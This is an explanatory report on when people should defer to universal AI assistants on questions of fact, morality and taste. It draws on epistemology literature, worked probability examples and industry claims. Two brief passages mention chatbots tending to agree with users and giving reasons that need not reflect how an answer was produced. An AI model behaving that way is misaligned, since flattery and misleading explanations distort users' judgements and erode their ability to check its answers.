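# Universal expert AI assistants and how far people defer to them on truth, morality and taste

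## What a universal expert assistant is, and what it means to defer to one

A universal expert assistant is an AI system that answers questions on any subject at or near the level of a human specialist. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini come closest today. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce suitable replies to what users type. The same chatbot can explain a blood test, draft a lease, comment on a poem and offer a view on whether to forgive a brother. People have always relied on experts, but a human expert covers one field and is not always available. An adviser that covers every field, at any hour and at little or no cost, raises the question of how far people will, and should, let it decide what they believe.

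Deference means believing or doing something largely because an adviser said so, not because one has judged the reasons. Much deference is harmless, and a good deal of it is necessary. It is a concern when the assistant is wrong, or when people ought to judge for themselves even if the assistant is right. Both cases are called overreliance. The opposite fault, underreliance, is rejecting advice that is right, and it also does harm.

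### How near the universal expert is

Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, stated the industry's claim plainly when the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025: "It's like talking to an expert — a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" (Pique Newsmagazine, *OpenAI releases GPT-5*). At a briefing before the launch, he had compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student (BBC, *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*).

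OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands". It extended the claim to taste, crediting the model with an eye for aesthetics and writing of "literary depth and rhythm". The only figure in it that compares the model with working professionals comes from an internal test covering more than 40 occupations, in which OpenAI found GPT-5 comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases. That result falls well short of expertise in every subject. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the BBC at the time that the launch might be "mostly marketing".

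Models have improved a great deal since. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) tests them on tasks from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years' experience on average. In updated results, the best model's work beat or tied with the professional's in roughly 74% of comparisons. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent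 checks* (2026).

Yet the best model scores only 38.3% on a test of professional spreadsheet work that appears alongside *DAYJOB*, Surge AI's benchmark for tax work. Surge AI sells data and testing to AI developers and designed the test itself, so it has some interest in making it hard, but that alone doesn't explain so wide a gap. Chatbots already meet the "any subject" half of the definition, in that they will attempt almost anything. They meet the "specialist level" half on many tasks but not on others, and users get no reliable warning of which.

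ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from about 900 million in February, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The true number of people is probably somewhat lower, since one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, a problem that Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* traces to a study by OpenAI. CTV News's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* quotes the company's statement on passing its first billion in July, "As people gain confidence in the technology, they use it more deeply," though growing confidence doesn't show that the technology has become more reliable.

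Some people hope that such systems will also earn trust on the large questions of strategy and judgement that policy analysts and public commentators now answer. One proposal, from the world of forecasting software, calls them "AI intellectuals". Its defenders argue that the commentators whom careful readers trust most work mainly from public information, so their advantage lies in method, which software can reproduce. Trust in the software should then rest on a record that anyone can inspect, such as forecasts scored against events, rather than on authority or charm. People already take such questions to human thinkers with known biases, few of whom would agree to be tested, so the defenders conclude that a system twice as good and more honest would leave everyone better off. To those who fear a loss of control, they reply that hardly anyone worries about the electrical engineering inside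 a computer, and that people have gained by leaving it to engineers.

That analogy is the proposal's weak point, because a badly wired computer stops working and its owner finds out, while a bad judgement about a country's strategy may take twenty years to show, and even then people will dispute the cause. Defenders concede that such judgements are hard to test, but reply that those of human thinkers are just as hard to test. That is true, but it is as much a reason to trust the humans less as to trust the machines more. Defenders also concede that the most popular commentators owe their following more to marketing than to accuracy. If readers do not reward accuracy in people, it is unclear why they would reward it in machines. So far the proposal rests on argument and its backers' experience with forecasting tools, with little hard data.

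### Relying, deferring and being convinced

Suppose Ruth has an old beech at the end of her garden, with shelves of fungus growing at the foot of the trunk. She sends a photograph to an assistant and asks whether the tree is safe. The assistant replies that the tree could fall and that she should have it taken down. She rings a tree surgeon, who cuts it down.

Ruth has relied on the answer. Reliance means acting on an adviser's answer, whatever the motive, and an onlooker can't see the motive. Ruth may have believed the answer, thought it was probably wrong but not worth the risk of ignoring, or wanted more light in the kitchen and used the answer as an excuse. Researchers who count how often people follow an AI's advice are measuring reliance, and they need a further step before they can call it deference.

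Someone who believes a tree is dangerous largely because an assistant said so is deferring to the assistant. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) illustrates deference with a physicist who teaches that matter has more than four phases. The listeners haven't checked the claim, but they change their minds because the physicist seems to know the subject. Deferring in this way lets people use expertise they lack, and it is rational unless they have good grounds to doubt the claim or the person making it.

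Suppose the reply instead explains that this fungus rots roots, that a beech with rotten roots can fall in a wind, and that the wind here blows towards the house. Ruth follows the steps and sees for herself that the tree has to go, so she is convinced by reasons. Landes and colleagues give a parallel case, in which a friend talks someone out of buying a flashy downhill mountain bike by pointing out that they will only ride it five flat, paved miles to work. The friend need not know much about bicycles, and the point would be just as good coming from a stranger or a known liar. This suggests a rough test: Ruth was deferring if she would drop her belief on learning that the answer came from a worthless source.

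In practice, people often defer and follow reasons at the same time. Ruth can work out for herself that rotten roots can make a tree fall, but she has only the assistant's word that this fungus rots roots. Landes and colleagues speak of partial deference when an adviser's word is one of several supports for a belief, though some philosophers reserve the term "deference" for cases where the adviser's word overrides everything else. Almost any argument on an unfamiliar subject includes claims the listener has to take on trust, so "I was convinced by the reasons" is a weaker defence than it sounds.

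It is weaker still when the reasons are bad. Suppose the reply had instead been that the tree is sound because its crown is full and green. Ruth looks up, sees a full green crown, finds the argument sensible and leaves the tree standing. But a beech can have a healthy-looking crown while its roots decay. Ruth did not defer here; she judged the argument for herself and wrongly accepted it. Urging her to think for herself would not have helped, since she already had, but a second opinion might have. Someone who defers to a good adviser can easily end up nearer the truth than someone who carefully weighs a poor argument.

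Philosophers use the term epistemic dependence for holding beliefs whose support lies with someone or something else, out of one's own reach. It is a condition rather than a single act of deferring. Ruth defers on a particular afternoon, but she is barely dependent, because she can pay a tree surgeon a modest fee to test the wood. The Riemann proof is a clearer case. It consists of 17 million lines of computer code. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but, for now, do not know why. Their dependence is about as safe as dependence gets, because several separate programs checked every step. Few of the answers people get from a chatbot have had a comparable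 check.

Philosophers also disagree about what sort of source a chatbot is. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, takes up Freiman's suggestion that beliefs acquired from conversational AI are a separate class, "technology-based belief". They differ from beliefs based on testimony because their source is not human, and from beliefs based on an instrument such as a thermometer because the AI answers in sentences. Landes and colleagues think deference to a language model is especially inappropriate because its advice comes from statistical likelihoods in language rather than a concern for truth. This reason seems weak for matters of fact. A barometer has no concern for truth either, but sailors reasonably rely on it because its readings have a record of accuracy. The objection is stronger where such a record is hard to compile, as with much moral advice, which was the subject of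 their study.

### Three kinds of question

Whether the beech is rotten is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on what Ruth or the assistant thinks. Once the tree is down, the stump will show who was right. Many factual questions are never settled so clearly. On the causes of a war or next year's prices, the most anyone can ask for is the answer that the evidence supports at the time. But these questions still have true answers, so one can in principle count how often an adviser is right, and the case for deferring is stronger the more often that happens.

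Suppose that the danger is small, and that Ruth's neighbour begs her to spare the beech. The neighbour is ninety, rarely goes out, and has looked at the tree from her window for fifty years. Whether Ruth may fell it anyway is a moral question, which examining the stump afterwards cannot answer. Some philosophers hold that moral questions have true answers just as factual ones do, and others deny it. Ruth cannot wait for them to agree. A workable standard is that a good answer gets the facts of the case right and rests on reasons that hold up when the people affected object. Some answers plainly fail this standard, such as poisoning the tree at night and blaming the fungus, but many remain open.

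Most people, philosophers included, find it odd when someone believes that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so. Landes and colleagues conclude that how a person arrives at a moral answer matters as well as the answer. If they are right, the objection to deferring would apply even to an adviser with a perfect record. Some advocates of artificial moral advisers put the consequences first and conclude that people should let a machine judge if it judges better than they do.

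The standard for a right answer is most in doubt in matters of taste, such as whether the garden would be more beautiful without the tree. On one view, the answer depends only on what Ruth will enjoy. That is a question of fact about Ruth, and an assistant with a long record of her likes might predict the answer better than she could. On another view, experienced people notice things in a garden that others miss, so their agreement over the years is evidence of beauty. Even so, it seems to miss the point of a garden to call it lovely on a designer's word without having looked at it.

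Users' questions are seldom only about truth, morality or taste. Whether to leave a boyfriend, for example, depends on facts about how he has behaved, on promises and obligations, and on something close to taste. OpenAI advertised GPT-5 as an expert in anything, but in the week of the launch, the BBC reported, it also announced that ChatGPT would not give a verdict on that question and would instead help the user think it through.

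### An older worry

In 1784 the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant published an essay on what enlightenment is. He defined it as a person's emergence from self-imposed immaturity, and immaturity as the inability to use one's understanding without guidance from another. Kant was writing about adults, and the German word he used, *Unmündigkeit*, does not imply youth here. He wrote that laziness and cowardice keep them immature, because immaturity is so comfortable. He described a person who says "I need not exert myself at all" because he has a book to serve as his understanding, a pastor to serve as his conscience and a physician to decide his diet.

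The book and the pastor correspond roughly to questions of fact and questions of right and wrong. A universal assistant does the work of every guardian, whereas Kant's contemporaries had to go to a different one for each kind of question. Those guardians might contradict one another, and then a person would at least have had to choose between them.

Kant's motto, "Have courage to use your own understanding!", makes his charge sound broader than it is. He called immaturity self-imposed when it comes from a lack of resolve, not a lack of understanding. Ruth has never studied fungi, so she isn't being cowardly when she takes an expert's word about them. Kant's example of the physician is awkward for the same reason. Most people today would call it sensible to follow a doctor's advice on diet, although ignoring that advice in 1784 may not have done a patient much harm.

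Kant blamed the person, while Coeckelbergh looks more to the person's surroundings. He writes about epistemic agency, the control people have over their beliefs, and adapts another philosopher's example. Claire, raised among racists to think white people superior, later learns that science doesn't support the belief. Nobody forbids her to change her mind, but doing so becomes harder if the feeds she reads carry only voices that agree with her, or if an AI system shows her a correlation between skin colour and success without mentioning causes. This can happen without anyone intending it. Coeckelbergh argues from a constructed case, and mainly about social media, so the size of any such effect from chatbots would have to be measured.

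### The order of the judgements

To judge whether someone defers too much to an assistant, we first need to know when deferring is reasonable at all, which may well differ between fact, morals and taste. We then need to know how often the assistant is right on the subject and what else shapes its answers, such as a tendency to agree with the user or the choices of the company that built it. Without this knowledge, measurements of how far people defer mean little. For example, someone who follows an assistant nine times in ten is doing well if it is right nineteen times in twenty, but badly if it is right half the time.

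The report covers experiments before everyday use because, in an experiment on a factual question, the researcher knows the right answer and can tell good reliance from bad. Everyday use then shows whether people behave the same way when the question is their own. Dependence comes next because it takes longer to find out whether repeated deference leads to it, in one person or across a society. Remedies come last because a measure that reduces bad deference may also reduce good deference, so judging whether it was worthwhile requires telling the two apart.

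## Deciding when to defer on a question of fact

The usual reason for deferring on a question of fact is that someone else is more likely to know the answer. Kant, however, made thinking for oneself a basic rule for avoiding error, and many later philosophers have built this ideal into their accounts of knowledge. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) called the ideal romantic and unrealistic, and argued that people who try to follow it end up with worse beliefs.

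### Hardwig's case for relying on experts

Hardwig starts from beliefs for which he has no evidence of his own, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, or that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could collect the evidence for any one of them, but not for all. But he has good reason to believe that somebody else has good reasons. A cancer researcher has the studies, and Hardwig has grounds for thinking that the researcher did the work properly. He argues that this makes his own belief rational, although his trust in the researcher adds nothing to the evidence about smoking.

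Hardwig thinks a belief he takes from experts is rational even if he could never do the research, judge its quality or understand it. He mentions that he struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus, and he doubts that he could ever obtain the evidence for relativity. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew, which he considers absurd.

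Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper from the early 1980s that has 99 authors and rests on 47 recorded events. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and one group spent about 60 more person-years analysing a third of it. Many of the authors did not know how a given number in the paper was arrived at.

Hardwig concludes that a layperson may raise objections, but only the expert can judge whether they are any good, and the layperson may have to give up an objection that still seems sound. In his view, a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the illness and make his own diagnosis. Hardwig does allow people to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. When the best experts are divided, he recommends suspending belief, and admits that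 anyone who cannot wait will have to choose on some basis other than reason.

Hardwig's argument depends on a claim he discusses only briefly, that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layperson's. He can nearly take this for granted with human experts, because he defines an expert as someone who has carried out a long, systematic inquiry of a kind that works. A chatbot has no such history of inquiry into beech fungi, so its user needs another reason to think it the better judge. The obvious reason would be a record of correct answers to similar questions, without which Hardwig's argument does not apply to the chatbot.

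### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Even if the record is good, it isn't clear what a person should do with their own view. Preemption is the view that an authority's answer should replace one's own reasons rather than being added to them. Joseph Raz developed it for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. Lackey (2018) sets out their case in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* and rejects it.

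Zagzebski gives the example of a driver at a red light. If the driver accepts the law's authority, she stops without weighing the risk of a fine against being late. She still knows she is late, but she does not count that as a reason to drive on.

Raz argues that someone who knows an adviser makes fewer mistakes than he does would do better to follow the adviser every time than to make up his own mind first and then give the adviser's view some extra weight. When the extra weight brings him round to the adviser's answer, his error rate falls to the adviser's, but when he still disagrees, it stays at his own, higher rate. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a green light comes on 75% of the time and a red one otherwise. Rats learn to pick green always, and are right 75% of the time. People pick green on about three quarters of the trials, and if they spread those guesses at random, they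 are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Lackey replies that some policies are better than always following the adviser, such as following the adviser except when one knows the adviser is wrong. To spot the exceptions, people have to keep using their own evidence. Her example is a churchgoer who regards his pastor as an authority on morals and hears from him that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word has replaced everything else the man knows about women, he has no grounds left for finding the claim outrageous. Zagzebski answers that someone can lose their authority by making an outrageous claim. For example, a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour should stop treating the doctor as a guide. Lackey thinks that this is still just weighing evidence, and it is hard to see how Zagzebski can avoid that objection.

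Lackey defends the total evidence view, on which an authority's answer is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. She compares experts to expert witnesses, who advise a jury without dictating its verdict. The pastor's case is easy on this view, since what the man already knows outweighs the pastor's word. The view is less helpful to people in closed groups, although Lackey treats such groups as a strong objection to preemption. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may carefully weigh all the evidence they have, but most of it came from white supremacists.

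Lackey argues that a layperson who can't tell which expert is right can still choose between them by judging who explains the matter better, listens more closely and is more open-minded. These may be useful signs among human experts, but they are close to worthless with chatbots, which explain things clearly and patiently whether or not they are right. Lackey also requires that an expert be reliable, and the decision to defer to a chatbot has to rest mostly on that requirement.

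### What a disagreement is worth

A numerical example shows where Raz is right and where Lackey is. Suppose Daniel photographs small greenish birds and wants to identify each as a willow warbler or a chiffchaff, two similar-looking species. He gets 70% right from the photographs, and an assistant gets 90% right. On photographs taken against the light, the assistant gets only 60% right, while Daniel, who has had years of practice with them, still gets 70%. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the assistant is equally likely to get a bird wrong whether or not Daniel does. On ordinary photographs, the chance that only the assistant is right is then 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27. The other figures are calculated in the same way.

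| Out of 100 photographs | Ordinary light (assistant 90%) | Against the light (assistant 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 42 |
| Only the assistant right | 27 | 18 |
| Only Daniel right | 7 | 28 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 12 |

In ordinary light, Daniel and the assistant disagree about 34 birds, and the assistant is right about 27 of them. Its probability of being right when they disagree is therefore 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), about 79%, so Daniel should take its answer. Against the light, that probability falls to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28), about 39%, so he should keep his own answer.

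Raz's argument holds for the ordinary photographs. If Daniel follows the assistant every time, he gets 90 right. If he defers in only half of the disagreements, chosen without any clue to who is right, he gets 80. But Raz assumed that there is "no other relevant information available", and Daniel sometimes has some. The two species sing quite differently, and the assistant has only the picture. Suppose he heard one bird in five and is right about 95% of those. If he keeps his own answer for them and follows the assistant on the rest, he gets 91, a small gain that illustrates Lackey's point. If the one in five are instead birds he only *feels* sure about, and he is right about 80% of them, the same policy gets him 88, which is worse than always deferring. The dispute between Raz and Lackey therefore depends largely on whether people can tell which disagreements they are right about.

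Daniel's own view is useful even when he defers to the assistant. In ordinary light, the assistant is right about 95% of the time when he agrees with it and 79% of the time when he doesn't. If he put his own view aside entirely, he would be 90% confident in both cases. He would miss that the assistant is more likely to be wrong when they disagree, which matters if a mistake would be serious.

Errors are rarely fully independent, since a bird that fools Daniel may well fool the assistant too. In the extreme case, the assistant's ten mistakes all fall among Daniel's thirty. The assistant is then right whenever they disagree, but when they agree they are right only 70 times in 80, or 87.5%. Correlation therefore affects how much agreement should reassure Daniel. With two possible answers, though, it never changes whom he should follow, because the cases where only the assistant is right always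 outnumber those where only Daniel is right by the difference in their overall accuracy, here 20 in 100.

This matters more when people check one assistant against another. If two assistants are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right about 99% of the time. If they make all the same mistakes, that answer is right only 90% of the time, so the second opinion adds no information. Assistants trained on much the same text probably fall somewhere in between. Agreement is also weaker evidence if Daniel put his own guess into the question, since the assistant may just have gone along with it.

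Daniel may not realise that the light affects the assistant's accuracy. If half his photographs are against the light and he treats them all alike, the assistant is right 75% of the time overall and in about 56% of their disagreements. He should still follow it, and will get 75 in 100 right, though he would get 80 if he knew which photographs to judge himself. If fewer than a third of his photographs were in ordinary light, he would do better to ignore the assistant. Users of a universal assistant are nearly always in something like this position, because they ask about everything and seldom know where it is weak. Many of their questions also have more than two possible answers, so both sides of a disagreement may be wrong.

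### Lange on deferring to AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) extends the debate about human experts to AI systems. He borrows a definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger, under which something is an authority for a person on a subject if the person correctly believes that it is in a substantially better position to know about the subject and is able and prepared to help. So a chatbot could be an authority on fungi for Ruth, the owner of the beech, but not for her tree surgeon. Lange calls an AI system that meets this definition an artificial epistemic authority. He thinks some systems qualify, because they already give reliable advice and outperform human experts in certain narrow fields. He doesn't think it matters that their workings are opaque, since most patients can't follow their doctor's reasoning either.

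Preemption looks more attractive when the expert is such a system than when it is a person. These systems don't get tired, and Lange adds that they work free of social and economic pressure. That claim is doubtful when a system's maker needs paying customers. Lange still rejects preemption for AI because he thinks three familiar objections to it become stronger.

Human authorities sometimes overlook a reason that the layperson has. Lange expects users to assume that an AI system with an impressive record has already considered their reasons, and so not to mention them. He also takes up Lackey's worry about people trapped with bad authorities. A human authority may reveal that it is unreliable by hesitating or contradicting itself. He thinks AI systems offer fewer such signs and also shape what else their users read. A doctor who defers to a colleague's verdict over her own reasoning can usually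 reconstruct how the colleague reached it. If she defers to a program that gives only its output, she has no reasons to replace the ones she gave up.

These objections apply more to a program that labels X-rays than to a chatbot, which expresses uncertainty, gives reasons and will discuss them for as long as the user likes. But this may not be much of an improvement, because the reasons a chatbot gives need not be what produced its answer. They can make an answer look explained when it isn't, which a bare label such as "tumour, 93%" doesn't do. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) also links the reasoning steps that models display to a tendency to credit the models with superior knowledge and defer to them.

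Lange's own proposal is a total evidence view, on which an AI system's answer contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. In practice the user should defer by default, and hold back in four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
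- the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

Daniel heard the bird sing, which is a reason of the last kind. Lange suggests that users either tell the system about such a reason and ask again, or weigh the reason themselves.

Lange's rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests. When none of the four exceptions applies, the user defers, as Zagzebski would advise. The two views differ over checking, which Lange hopes will also keep human experts in practice. His rule assumes that users will notice when an exception applies, but a user who knows little about a subject often won't.

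Lange concludes that few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on that accuracy and a way for users to notice errors. Some medical imaging systems come close, because they have gone through strict clinical trials and a clinician can question odd results. A universal assistant has no single field in which anyone could validate it. On a strict reading of the first exception, its users should not defer to it on most questions, which seems too strong. Daniel has seen his assistant identify nine birds in ten correctly, and he would be foolish to ignore it just because nobody has formally tested it on warblers. A sensible reading would count a user's own record of checked answers as some validation, but only for the kind of question checked.

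### Whether an AI system can be an expert or an authority

The philosophers Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems cannot be experts, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. They oppose the idea that people have an obligation to rely on a system because it predicts accurately. In their view, a human can become an expert and an authority by successfully making the system part of their own thinking, so that the two form a hybrid. According to a University of Zurich notice, IBME's *New Publication*, they also hold that AI systems can have "weak authority" in certain contexts.

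They may well be right about the word "expert", but this doesn't show that Daniel should ignore the assistant. Its 90% is the same whether or not it understands the subject. Understanding matters because people who have it can usually handle unfamiliar cases, whereas a system without it may fail without warning when the questions change. That is a reason to test the assistant on new kinds of question and to be slow to extend trust from one kind to the next. A radiologist who knows what the software tends to miss is a clear example of the hybrid. Ruth is a less clear one, because she knows nothing about fungi and contributes little more than a photograph.

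Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, argues against the view that laypeople may trust opaque AI systems in the same way they trust human experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Ross (2022) had proposed judging the transparency of AI by comparison with highly trained experts. Boisseau denies that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" owed the same blind trust just because both are opaque. In a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also objects to presenting AI systems as if they made decisions or issued diagnoses.

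She has a good case against the analogy in that form. A patient can't follow a surgeon's reasoning, but other surgeons can, and they can catch a bad argument. Hardwig relied on this when he said that peers will expose biased experts. Often nobody can follow the workings of a large neural network, including the people who built it. But people trust opaque experts because of their training and results, not because of their opacity. If an AI system has good results, they are still a reason to trust it, even though the analogy fails.

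Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer Boisseau in roughly this way. They point out that the analogy aims to show only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other, and that AI may be a new case that is partly both. This defends the analogy by weakening its conclusion, which leaves open whether any given system is an authority.

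Rico Hauswald (2025) goes further and changes the definition of an authority. According to Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Hauswald sees three options: deny that language models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or revise the idea of an authority so that it doesn't require beliefs. Hauswald chooses the third. On his account, deferring to something means treating facts about it as strong enough evidence of the truth to base a belief on. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this would make a tree's rings an authority on its age. The objection succeeds against the definition, since nobody defers to a tree. The practical advice still holds, because anyone who wants to know the age of Ruth's beech should count the rings.

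Mizrahi objects instead that language models can't take responsibility for what they tell people. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, sees a similar problem in research, where scientists' trust in one another is widely thought to require people who answer for their work. A doctor who may lose her licence has a reason to be careful, and a patient can count on that without knowing any medicine. A chatbot faces no such penalty, so its users have to rely on test results or on whatever pressure courts and customers put on its maker.

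Bell suggests treating the AI system as if it were a human adviser and seeing which of the usual grounds for trust carry over. Track record and evidence of bias do, but sincerity and having to live with the consequences of being wrong don't. Bell also counts consensus among AI systems as a ground for choosing between them, though this is safe only to the extent that their errors are independent. For someone deciding whether to believe an answer, knowing which grounds apply is more useful than settling whether the AI counts as an authority.

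### What a user can check

The most useful thing to know is who has been right in past disagreements on the same kind of question. Daniel can note down the birds on which he and the assistant differed, find out later what they were, and count how often each was right. He then doesn't need to estimate how accurate each of them is or hope that their errors are independent. A dozen cases won't settle much, but they are better than an impression, especially as people remember the times they were right. He should count different kinds of question separately, as far as he can tell them apart, and start again when the assistant changes, because its abilities may have changed too. Lange, drawing on a 2024 survey, still listed competition-level mathematics among AI's weak points, and this year Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

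Such a count is possible only for questions whose true answers become known. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) makes falsifiability a condition of trust, alongside competence and good conduct. A user can apply a simple version of this condition by asking what would show the answer to be wrong and whether anyone could check. If nobody could, the user will have to rely on the assistant's record on similar questions that do get settled, and should believe the answer less firmly.

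Users can also ask themselves what they know that the assistant doesn't. It can't consider a song it never heard or a symptom nobody mentioned. It is better for users to supply the missing fact and ask again, without revealing which answer they favour, than to overrule the assistant at once. If the answer still looks wrong, it is worth consulting a second source, preferably one that relies on different evidence, such as a measurement or a person who has examined the thing itself.

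Ruth has little of this evidence. She has never checked the assistant's verdicts on trees against the stumps, and her photograph doesn't show the roots. She would do best to keep people out from under the beech and pay the tree surgeon to test the wood before he cuts anything.

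## Deciding when to defer on what is good or beautiful

Suppose the tree surgeon tests Ruth's beech and finds that it will probably stand for years. Ruth would still like more light in the kitchen, and her ninety-year-old neighbour still begs her to spare the tree. Ruth asks the assistant whether felling it would be wrong. It says no, and she books the surgeon again. Most people would find it odd to take anyone's word about what she owes her neighbour, even if the answer were right. Nobody would mind her taking the surgeon's word about the wood, or a chemist's about which cleaning products not to mix.

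### The puzzle of moral deference

On questions of fact, the case for deferring to someone is that they are more often right. Sarah McGrath, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), argued that anyone who believes in moral facts should accept the same case for deferring on morality. If some moral facts are hard to discover, some people will be better at discovering them, and taking their word should seem no stranger than taking a geographer's. Davia and Palmira illustrate the puzzle in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*. It seems sensible for Luc to believe that Tartu is in Estonia because a friend who knows geography says so, but not for John to believe that eating meat is permissible because a friend he regards as a moral expert says so.

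Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, is not convinced that the absence of moral facts would explain why people refuse to defer on moral questions. People who thought there was nothing to know would stop making moral judgements, but people who refuse to defer think it important to make up their own minds.

Controversy doesn't explain the oddness either, since taking a friend's word that torturing babies is wrong seems at least as odd as taking it about eating meat. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, thinks such extreme examples mislead. In one, a man sees a child drowning, worries about his expensive new suit and phones a friend to ask what to do. Sliwa thinks the man's ignorance disturbs us, but that it is a very good thing he called, given that he didn't know.

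Much apparent moral advice is about facts, and McGrath sets those cases aside. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, separates three kinds of deference. In empirical deference, Ruth relies on the assistant only for facts, such as whether a beech survives heavy pruning. In derivative deference, she tells it that she cares about kindness and about the free use of her own garden, and lets it decide which should take priority. In foundational deference, she asks whether an old woman's attachment to a view matters at all, and adopts its answer. Howell finds empirical deference harmless, derivative deference somewhat troubling and foundational deference the worst. Chatbot users can easily slide from one kind to another, because "Is it all right to cut it down?" could be a request for any of them.

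### Losing understanding and losing virtue

Hills thinks that people who defer miss out on moral understanding. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can also reason from the facts that make it wrong to the verdict, and from the verdict back to those facts, in this case and in similar ones. These abilities come mostly from practice. Ruth has her answer about the beech, but if her neighbour next asks her to stop burning leaves, she will have to go back to the assistant.

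Understanding also affects how much credit a person deserves. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who gives it only because somebody told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he didn't choose the act for the reasons that make it right, so she denies it moral worth. Howell disagrees, arguing that if Sally learns from her priest that lying is wrong, and later tells the truth because lying is wrong, she acts for the right reason, wherever she learned it. Hills could answer that Sally still doesn't know what is wrong with lying, which she will need to know when a lie would spare someone pain.

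Howell has his own explanation. He imagines Google Morals, an app that reliably answers every moral question. One of its users, Urkel, knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions, so he looks up the basic judgements and reasons perfectly from them. Ursula is bad at explaining herself, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Urkel has far more of what Hills calls understanding, but Howell thinks Ursula has something admirable that Urkel lacks.

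Howell traces the problem with moral deference to a lack of virtue, which he understands as a settled disposition to act, feel and judge in certain ways, with feelings and judgements that support one another. A person who gets a moral belief from an app doesn't get the feelings that would support it. Someone who learns from the app that he should give more to the poor may give the money but resent doing so. Howell finds the fault in the person rather than in the act of deferring, and he accepts that such a person should often still defer.

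Hills replies that a belief someone has worked out alone can be just as cut off from their feelings, and that taking a good adviser's word might be a first step towards virtue. Howell is partly predicting how deferring affects people's characters, and he supports this with invented examples. Researchers would have to find out whether years of consulting an assistant would make Ruth colder towards her neighbour.

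Another difference from Howell's app is that a chatbot will give its reasons and discuss them. Ruth gains what Hills wants her to have if she follows those reasons and can use them next time. But if she skips to the verdict, she will have little to say when her ninety-year-old neighbour asks why the tree had to go, except that the assistant said she could. Howell thinks that people who can only point to an authority in that situation have failed those they answer to, and he seems right.

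### Finding a moral expert

McGrath argues that the oddity arises because moral experts are hard to identify. Someone who knows nothing about meteorology can check a forecast by looking out of the window. But a person can check whether an adviser is usually right about morals only if they can already recognise the right answers, in which case they need the adviser less. Howell replies that people can test an adviser on questions they are sure of and then trust it on harder ones. They can also take other people's word for who is an expert, as they do with scientists. Hills adds that an adviser needs only the experience and judgement for the question at hand, and doesn't have to be right about everything.

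Howell also gives an example that McGrath's explanation doesn't fit. A man loses his memory and discovers that he used to believe abortion was wrong. It would be odd for him to readopt the belief for that reason alone, although he has no reason to think his earlier self less reliable than his present one. So the difficulty of finding an expert probably doesn't fully explain why moral deference seems strange. Davia and Palmira think the strangeness comes from deferring to an equal, since McGrath's puzzle concerns two people who know the same facts and think equally well. That explanation hardly covers a chatbot, which has far more information than Ruth about trees and property law, but only what she has typed about her neighbour.

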